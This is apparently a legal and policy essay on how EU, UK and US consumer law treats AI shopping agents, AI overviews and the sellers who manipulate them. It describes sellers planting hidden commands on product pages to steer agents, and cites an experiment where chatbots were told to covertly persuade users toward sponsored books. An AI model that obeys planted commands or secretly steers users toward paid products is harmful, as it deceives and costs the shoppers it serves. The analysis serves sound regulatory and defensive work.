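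The judges gave several reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews organised material into a new, self-contained answer, and only Google controlled the software. German courts have treated search engines more leniently because people need ordinary search to use the internet, but they do not need AI overviews. Labelling the text as AI-generated did not shift the job of checking it to the reader, whereas in Walters the warnings had helped OpenAI to win. Google also had notice because the publishers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still returned similar claims. Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

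The court, like Volokh, worried that a victim might otherwise have no remedy for a claim that exists only in the AI's answer. This worry doesn't arise when an overview accurately repeats a fake purifier review. But the points about control and self-contained answers still apply, so a German court might well treat such a summary as the AI company's own statement. The ruling is only preliminary and protects the reputation of businesses, so it doesn't settle what an AI company owes consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

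### AI companies as traders and publishers

If an AI company loses the hosting shield, its liability depends on the ordinary rules. An AI company is a trader under the directive when it supplies an assistant to consumers as part of its business, so a false claim about the assistant's accuracy can be an unfair practice.

A recommendation of the purifier is harder to classify. If the AI company earns a commission on the sale, it is promoting the product. If it earns nothing, a national authority would have to treat the recommendation as part of the service the company supplies to its user. That reading is plausible, because the user came for the recommendation, but it is untested.

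If the directive applies, the authority has two main options. It could allege a misleading action, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, or it could argue that the company fell short of professional diligence, which depends on what a competent provider would do. A company would probably fail that standard if its agent had no protection against hidden commands, but probably not if the agent missed a well-written review by a paid but genuine buyer, because neither people nor language models are good at recognising such reviews.

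The UK requires publishers to take reasonable steps against fake reviews. This duty is easier to apply because it expressly covers information derived from reviews. A shop that generates an AI summary of its own reviews clearly has this duty. A company whose chatbot summarises what reviewers on other websites liked probably has it too, since the CMA counts search services as publishers and the Act covers making review information available by any means.

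The AI company would object that it can't match reviews to purchases as a shop can. That is a good argument about which steps are reasonable, but it doesn't remove the duty. The company could examine how well each site polices its reviews, stop using the worst sites, and correct its summaries when a site identifies fakes. It is less clear whether the duty covers a recommendation that never mentions reviews. If the model chose the purifier partly for its 4.3 stars, reviews influenced the answer. But reviews influence almost every product recommendation, so a court might not want to extend the duty that far.

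### The CMA's guidance on AI agents

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as for those of its staff, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If the purifier company rents a customer service chatbot that invents a noise figure, it can't avoid responsibility in a CMA investigation by blaming the supplier, though it may be able to recover its losses under their contract.

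The CMA expects businesses to consider what data and prompts an AI agent needs, test it before deployment, have people check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks the law might have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine.

In one of the CMA's examples, which closely resembles a shopping assistant, a deal comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers for their preferences and find the cheapest match. The results should be accurate and fit the customer's criteria, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

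The CMA does not address cases where a third party deceives a business's AI agent. Suppose the comparison agent reads the purifier company's false figure of 31 decibels and passes it on to a customer. An employee who copied that figure from the manufacturer's brochure would also have given the customer false information, and the employer's good faith would mainly affect the penalty. Since the CMA compares agents to employees, the business is probably responsible for its agent's false statement too.

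The comparison between AI agents and employees works less well for hidden commands, because an employee would not start promoting a manufacturer's products on the instruction of hidden text in a brochure. But hidden commands are a well-known weakness of AI agents, and the CMA tells businesses to test agents for problems before deploying them. A business that never tested for this weakness could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

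The guidance concerns businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. A personal shopping agent works for the customer, but its provider is still a business with customers of its own. Discussing the CMA's research on the risks of AI agents in *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) report that the regulator's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or delegates it to a bot. They are less sure that the tests based on the average consumer and the transactional decision would still be appropriate if customers' agents dealt directly with merchants' agents.

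### Hidden promotion by the AI company itself

An AI company can also deceive shoppers without a seller planting text. For example, the purifier company could pay the AI company to recommend its purifier.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this would work. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software picked a random fifth of the books it displayed and secretly marked them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

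| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

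In the last column, participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The instruction to persuade mattered, but the chat format made little difference by itself. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

The chatbots could usually promote the sponsored books without lying. They praised these books lavishly, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. This makes regulation difficult, because a lukewarm description of a rival product is hard to prove false.

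The researchers also offered participants a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the share didn't differ significantly between versions, so people a chatbot had persuaded valued their choices about as much as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions with persuasion.

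The effect of labels is uncertain. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the margin of error is consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. The two figures also come from separate experiments about three weeks apart. Even a 12-point drop would leave the chatbot very persuasive. However, choosing a cheap e-book in one sitting differs from buying a $195 appliance, and people may resist more when they are spending their own money.

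Consumer law relies heavily on labels for paid promotion. The EU blacklist bans undisclosed paid positions in search results, so a chatbot that labelled the purifier "Sponsored" could comply with the ban and still steer the shopper away from every rival product. An authority would then have to show under the general rules that the sales talk was misleading. The FTC is stricter about paid rankings, and an AI company that sold its recommendations while promising impartial advice would be in much the same position as LendEDU, the loan comparison site.

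Section 230 would probably not protect the company, because its own instructions would have produced the sales talk. LeadClick lost Section 230 immunity over a smaller contribution to its affiliates' fake news sites.

### The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, addresses a different kind of hidden steering, which is ideological. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC claims that AI companies have led users to expect output that faithfully serves the users' own objectives, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another objective may deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what it regards as historical injustices.

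Reed Smith (2026) explains that a company could avoid liability by clearly and repeatedly disclosing its system's other objectives. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough if the company's marketing implied that users were getting the best possible answer.

This reasoning applies better to secret advertising than to ideology. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm that advises advertisers, says the theory covers output that a company steers away from a correct answer without telling users. A payment from the purifier company would be strong evidence of such steering. The FTC could prove the payment from bank records, without deciding which answer to a disputed question is accurate.

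The proposal would do much less about planted content. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", errors caused by the limits of the technology, which it doesn't regard as deceptive in themselves. A chatbot's reliance on a fake comparison site is closer to an error than to deliberate steering. The AI company could still be liable if it misrepresented how often its system makes such errors.

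In comments with two other advocacy groups, EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, that it exceeds the FTC's powers, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on AI companies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) also criticizes the proposal, comparing it to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television ads for sugary foods aimed at children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

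Arnold & Porter also expects a dispute over the FTC's suggestion that federal law may override state rules, such as Colorado's AI act, if they push companies to alter outputs without telling users. These objections are weak against a case about undisclosed payments, which the FTC could bring under Section 5 without any new policy.

The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

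### Who pays when a deceived agent buys

Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a quiet purifier for under $200. The purifier company has put a false noise figure of 31 decibels in the page's code. The agent reads that figure and orders the machine for $195, but it actually makes 48 decibels.

The purifier company caused the loss and should bear it. If a separate retailer sold the machine, the buyer would normally claim a refund from the retailer, which could then try to recover the money from the purifier company. In the EU and the UK, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. US buyers have no such general right and depend on the seller's returns policy or on proving that the product doesn't match its description.

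All fifty states also have statutes similar to the FTC Act, and these state laws generally let consumers sue (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, *Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025). Many states also let successful consumers recover legal fees or a minimum amount of damages, which matters a great deal when the loss is $195. But the protection is uneven. Mississippi, for example, has imposed so many restrictions that consumers there have almost no practical right to sue.

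Sometimes the seller can't pay. The fake shops that appeared in ChatGPT's results took people's money and sent nothing, and their operators are hard to find. Unless the card company refunds the payment, the loss then falls on either the user or the agent's provider. Who has the better argument depends on what the user authorised:

- **The user approved the order.** The provider can argue that the user saw the item, the shop and the price. The user can reply that the approval screen showed nothing about why the agent had chosen them.
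- **The agent bought within its limits.** The user accepted some risk of a poor choice. They did not agree that the agent would follow a seller's commands, so the provider's argument is weaker if hidden text caused the purchase.
- **The agent broke its limits**, for example by paying $260. The provider's system failed to follow a clear instruction, and the user has the strongest claim of the three.

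The provider's terms will probably exclude as much liability as possible. EU and UK law restrict unfair terms in consumer contracts, while US courts are more willing to enforce such terms.

A US provider might also invoke Section 230, arguing that the false figure came from someone else's page. The user could answer that the complaint is about a purchase, not about publishing. Quinn Emanuel cites Lemmon v. Snap (2021) as an example of a product design claim that went ahead even though user content contributed to the harm. If courts apply that reasoning to agents, a provider would have less protection when its software buys the purifier than when it only recommends it.

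### Whether AI companies should have to filter manipulation

The main argument for a duty to filter is that an AI company can filter far more easily than its users can. It can automatically check every page for hidden text, and it can block a fake shop for everyone after one report. The company may also have little reason to filter voluntarily, because a user who overpays by $25 seldom finds out.

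Some invented figures show how the costs compare. Suppose an agent makes 1 million purchases a year and hidden commands change 1% of them, at an average cost to the user of $25. The total loss is

1,000,000 × 1% × $25 = $250,000.

A filter that stops 80% of these purchases saves users $200,000 a year, so it is worth having if it costs $50,000 to run. But if it also wrongly excludes the best product in 2% of purchases, and each of those 20,000 buyers ends up with something worth $15 less to them, users lose $300,000 and would be better off without the filter.

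The case for a duty therefore depends on how many honest products a filter removes. In experiments, Zheng and colleagues' detector cut the success of planted claims by nearly half with almost no loss in answer quality, whereas Luo and Chen's rule against little-known brands removed at least half of the legitimate recommendations. A filter like Luo and Chen's would hurt small sellers most. An AI company that was liable for every deception it missed might still choose one, because recommending only famous brands would be the safest policy.

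Limiting the duty to known manipulation avoids part of this problem, but then someone must decide when a company knows something. Meta told the court in Bouck that software, not people, had reviewed the fraudulent ads. The judge called this "confounding" and held that leaving the first check to a program didn't allow Meta to claim ignorance. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog found his treatment superficial, since companies now scan enormous amounts of material that no employee sees. Amazon and Walmart could face the same question, because their assistants could recognise false "Made in USA" claims when researchers asked. Either company could say that none of its employees knew about a particular listing, but this excuse gets weaker once someone has shown the company what its software can detect.

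A narrow duty is easier to defend than a general one. Hidden text that gives commands to shopping agents seldom has an honest purpose on a product page, and blocking a fake shop that the real retailer has reported doesn't harm honest sellers. Plausible reviews by paid owners are much less suitable for such a duty, because an AI company can't remove them without also removing many genuine ones. The UK already requires publishers of reviews to take reasonable steps of this kind, but a hidden command to choose the purifier may fall outside that duty because it is not a review.

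## Proposed rules on the manipulation of AI agents

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would give people more control over agents that buy for them but do much less to stop sellers from deceiving those agents. Its rules on agents bind the companies that supply them, and its new ban on deceptive interfaces protects "consumers". An authority that challenged practice D, the purifier company's hidden line, would still have to connect the line to a person. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics that drafts model laws, has written a rule that would remove this step by protecting the agent itself.

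### AI agents in the Digital Fairness Act

Article 3 of the proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, this includes AI systems that a person oversees. The definition does not depend on the one in the EU's AI Act. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, cites another law firm's view that it may therefore cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. It would presumably cover a feature like Amazon's, which buys an item when its price falls to a target, but apparently not a chatbot that recommends three purifiers and leaves the order to the shopper.

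Article 26 applies to traders that make automated systems available to consumers, whether the system is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent. When people first use an agent, they must choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- It asks only for contracts that meet criteria the user sets, for example on price.
- It never asks.

Users can change the setting at any time. When the agent asks, it must first show basic information, including the price and the merchant's identity. Consumers keep their legal rights even if they choose full autonomy, so a buyer who finds the purifier too loud could presumably still cancel within 14 days. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

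The strictest rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user chose. Dolejš reports that the disclosure duty is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents". Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy by itself, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Busch, the law professor whose work on agents the Commission cites in its impact assessment, calls the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal.

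The duty does not help with practice D, because the purifier company pays the provider nothing. Suppose a subscriber chooses the third setting and asks for a quiet purifier for up to €200. The hidden line makes the agent order the company's €195 model. The provider has no conflict of interest to disclose, so the order goes through. Under the first setting, the user would see the correct price and seller, but not why the agent had chosen that model.

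Users may also stop reading the confirmations. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the Commission for leaving people to protect themselves with off switches for addictive features, which she compares to cookie banners. Her objection applies to agents too. People who delegate their shopping to save time are unlikely to read every conflict-of-interest notice, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment a persuasive chatbot was nearly as effective with a warning and "Sponsored" labels as without them.

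Article 26 therefore protects users from their own agents if they pay attention. In *Digitalregeln*, a German collection of experts' comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch expects the article to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Protection from sellers who manipulate agents depends on the proposal's more general rules.

### The ban on deceptive interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing ban on dark patterns. But Article 25 binds only online platforms and does not apply to practices the UCPD covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface,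 which would include the purifier company on its own product page.

Article 10 refers to consumers, not their agents, so an interface that misleads software without affecting anyone's purchases seems to fall outside it. Practice D does affect purchases. If a shopper reads a recommendation altered by the hidden line, the authority has a good case that the line is likely to distort the shopper's behaviour. If the agent buys on its own, the authority would again have to argue that the agent's choice counts as the shopper's.

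The new article would still make the authority's work easier. Any breach of the new chapter on digital fairness, which includes Article 10, would be unfair in itself, so the authority would not have to prove a lack of professional diligence. Making text invisible to human visitors is a design choice, so the company could object only weakly that white text in a product description is content rather than interface design.

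The Commission could also go further without a new law. Article 10 comes with a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. If the blacklist included hidden instructions to shopping agents, authorities would not have to determine whose decision an instruction distorted. Opponents would probably argue that extending a ban on deceiving consumers to cover software is too fundamental a change for a delegated act, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

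Article 29 is another possible basis. It bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes. If the hidden line made an agent skip a confirmation its user had asked for, an authority could argue that the company had undermined the provider's compliance with Article 26. But Article 29 more naturally covers traders who evade their own duties, and it would not help against a line that changes the agent's choice without affecting its settings.

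### Reviews, paid posts and fines

The proposal would change less for the purifier company's other practices. According to its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the substance of the UCPD, including the rules on misleading omissions and the blacklist. It would therefore still ban commissioning fake reviews and falsely assuring consumers that reviews come from real buyers. The full blacklist would have 62 items, ten of them dark patterns.

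The Commission's power to update the list would cover digital design practices but not reviews. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole list. The 2005 blacklist had no item written for customer reviews, and authorities had to wait until 2022 for one. Under the proposal, they would again have to wait for the legislature to add an item for any new deceptive practice involving reviews.

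Article 11 would require influencers to label each paid communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and brands would have to make sure the influencers they pay do this. Fixed wording should be easy for a chatbot to recognise and repeat. On online platforms, however, influencers would have to use the platform's own disclosure function, and software that reads only the text of a post could miss the disclosure. The proposal defines influencers by their popularity with an audience, so Article 11 probably wouldn't cover the unknown purifier owners whom the company secretly pays for forum posts (practice C).

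The proposal would change enforcement more than it would change the review rules. The Commission now coordinates national authorities but cannot enforce consumer law directly, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Under the proposal, it could investigate infringements widespread across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The rule on maximum fines in coordinated national cases would stay the same.

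If the purifier company has worldwide sales of €5 million, 6% would be €300,000. A company that small would seldom cause enough harm for the Commission to take the case, so the new power matters more for large retailers and AI companies. A companion proposal would require companies based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in the EU. This should help against established foreign sellers, but a review broker that already hides its address is unlikely to appoint one.

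As of 12 November 2026, the day after publication, neither Parliament nor Council had taken a position, and either could still amend the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force. Busch and colleagues quote a timetable under which the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### The European Law Institute's model rule

Article 23(a) of the European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants is based on Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which forbids platforms from deceiving or manipulating their users or otherwise impairing their ability to make free and informed decisions. The model rule instead protects the digital assistant's ability to function.

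| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Practice D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Users of online platforms | Not covered on the company's own product page |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Consumers | Probably covered if a person acts on the altered recommendation, uncertain if the agent buys alone |
| European Law Institute, Article 23(a) | Model rule without legal force | Digital assistants | Covered if the line changes what the assistant does |

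Under the model rule, an authority would test the assistant with and without the hidden line, and a large difference in the results would be almost enough to prove the case. The authority would not have to identify a moment when the shopper made a decision, or ask what an observant and circumspect shopper would have noticed.

Manipulating an assistant is harder to define. Buecheler and colleagues found that best-seller claims can sway an assistant, and Allouah and colleagues found that honest rewriting can too. If the law treated any text that strongly influences an assistant as manipulation, ordinary advertising would become illegal whenever software read it. A court could avoid this by asking whether the text gives the assistant information relevant to the user's request. That test would allow a true noise figure but not a command to ignore other products. The rule should also prohibit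 a false noise figure because, although relevant, it deceives the assistant.

Protecting an assistant's ability to function could also unintentionally affect shops that block agents, as Amazon does. Whether shops must admit agents is a separate dispute about competition and security, and a rule against manipulation is a poor way to settle it.

It is also unclear whether the model rule covers failed attempts. Article 25 covers interfaces that deceive or manipulate, while the Commission's Article 10 requires only that they be likely to do so. If courts read the model rule like Article 25, a hidden line of text that every current assistant ignores might be lawful until an update made one of them vulnerable.

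Parliament or Council could get most of the benefit by adding "or automated systems acting for them" after "consumers" in Article 10. The proposal's definition of an automated system seems to leave out chatbots that only recommend products. This omission would matter little, because a person reads those recommendations and the word "consumers" should be enough.

### Duties for AI providers and technical standards

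Other reformers would change the agents or the systems they use. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarises a proposal for transparency rules on manipulation by agents and of agents, and for a duty to make agents resistant to hijacking. That duty would bind the AI company, which regulators can find and fine even when they can't trace an anonymous seller. But the law would need to define how much resistance is enough, since no provider can stop every hidden command.

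Busch proposes building consumer protection rules into commerce protocols, the shared technical formats through which agents and shops exchange product data, orders and payments. This would address the problem that automated purchases are too fast and numerous for any authority to review one by one. For example, a protocol could require a shop to send the purifier's noise level in a signed field, and require agents to treat everything in that field as data and never as an instruction. A command placed there would have no effect, and the seller's signature on a false figure would be strong evidence. The proposal would not cover the forums, blogs and ranking sites that agents also read, because that material does not arrive through a protocol.

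Two law professors, Mark Bartholomew and Shmuel Becher, want audited disclosure labels, data portability and an off switch. These measures address the user's dependence on one agent. Audited labels would let shoppers compare agents without trusting the providers' own descriptions, portability would make it easier to move to a better agent, and the off switch would let users stop using an agent. The measures could help against practice D if the auditors tested how well each agent resists hidden commands, because few users would otherwise know that they had a reason to switch.

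DSA Observatory (2026), a policy brief by a group of scholars published before the Commission's proposal, instead recommended rewriting the general clause. It would widen the definition of commercial practices to include all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. It would also add a standard of "digital professional diligence", which a trader would breach by exploiting a digital asymmetry. This standard suits practice D well, because the company relies on the difference between what the agent reads and what the shopper sees. The wider definition adds less, because the existing one is very broad and the Court of Justice has treated invisible metatags as advertising.

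### A draft bill in the US Congress

Like the Commission's Article 26, a draft federal bill in the United States focuses on the agent's loyalty. Senator Mark Warner published the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require AI agents to act transparently and in their users' best interests, and would create an FTC registry of trusted agents, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Large platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

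An agent that obeys a seller's hidden instruction is not acting in its user's best interests, so a provider that took no precautions might violate the bill. The bill's duties would not bind the purifier company, so the FTC would still have to use Section 5 against it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FTC would treat violations of the bill like violations of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. That should allow civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone does not.

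The draft also partly resembles Busch's plan. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, identify open protocols for agents, or publish model standards if none exist. These would include credentials that limit what an agent may do and auditable records of what it did. If the records showed which pages an agent had read before a purchase, they would fill one of the worst gaps in the evidence for a buyer's claim.

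About three months before the Commission's proposal, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court, on the record before it, considered the user who directs the agent to be the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud statute. A regulator could cite this to argue that whoever deceives the agent deceives the user. But the ruling concerned access to computers, and a person can be responsible for an agent's visit to a website without having been misled by anything on it.

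### Whether existing law is enough

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argues that existing law is sufficient and that new legal concepts would create uncertainty. *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that in March 2026 industry groups asked the Commission to pause its plans and enforce the existing rules first. After the proposal appeared, three retail associations called for effective enforcement and a focus on genuine gaps, without new burdens for companies that already comply (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

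This argument is strong for fake reviews. EU law already bans commissioning them, and the main problem is finding the sellers and brokers who do it, which another prohibition would not make easier. The warning about new concepts is also reasonable, because courts might need years to decide what it means to manipulate an assistant, and honest sellers would have to guess in the meantime.

Consumer and digital rights groups want new obligations, and BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* calls for clearer rules on AI contracting, among other things. Their best reply to industry is that a practice can spread for years while lawyers debate whether it is already illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but observes that the law has not stopped it, partly because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Delay also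 helps planted content spread, because sellers who gain from hidden commands give their competitors a reason to copy them.

The Commission estimates that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure covers measures on topics from subscription traps to in-game currencies, so it doesn't help much in judging whether new rules on agents are worth their cost.

The history of metatags supports both sides. The courts were slow. In BEST v Visys, the Court of Justice ruled five years after the search that turned up Visys's website. But by then Google had confirmed that it ignored keyword metatags when ranking pages, so a special ban on them would have been of little use by the time anyone enforced it. A rule against white text would probably become outdated just as quickly. A rule against any hidden instruction to a shopping agent would last longer and would place almost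 no burden on honest retailers, who have little reason to hide commands on their product pages.
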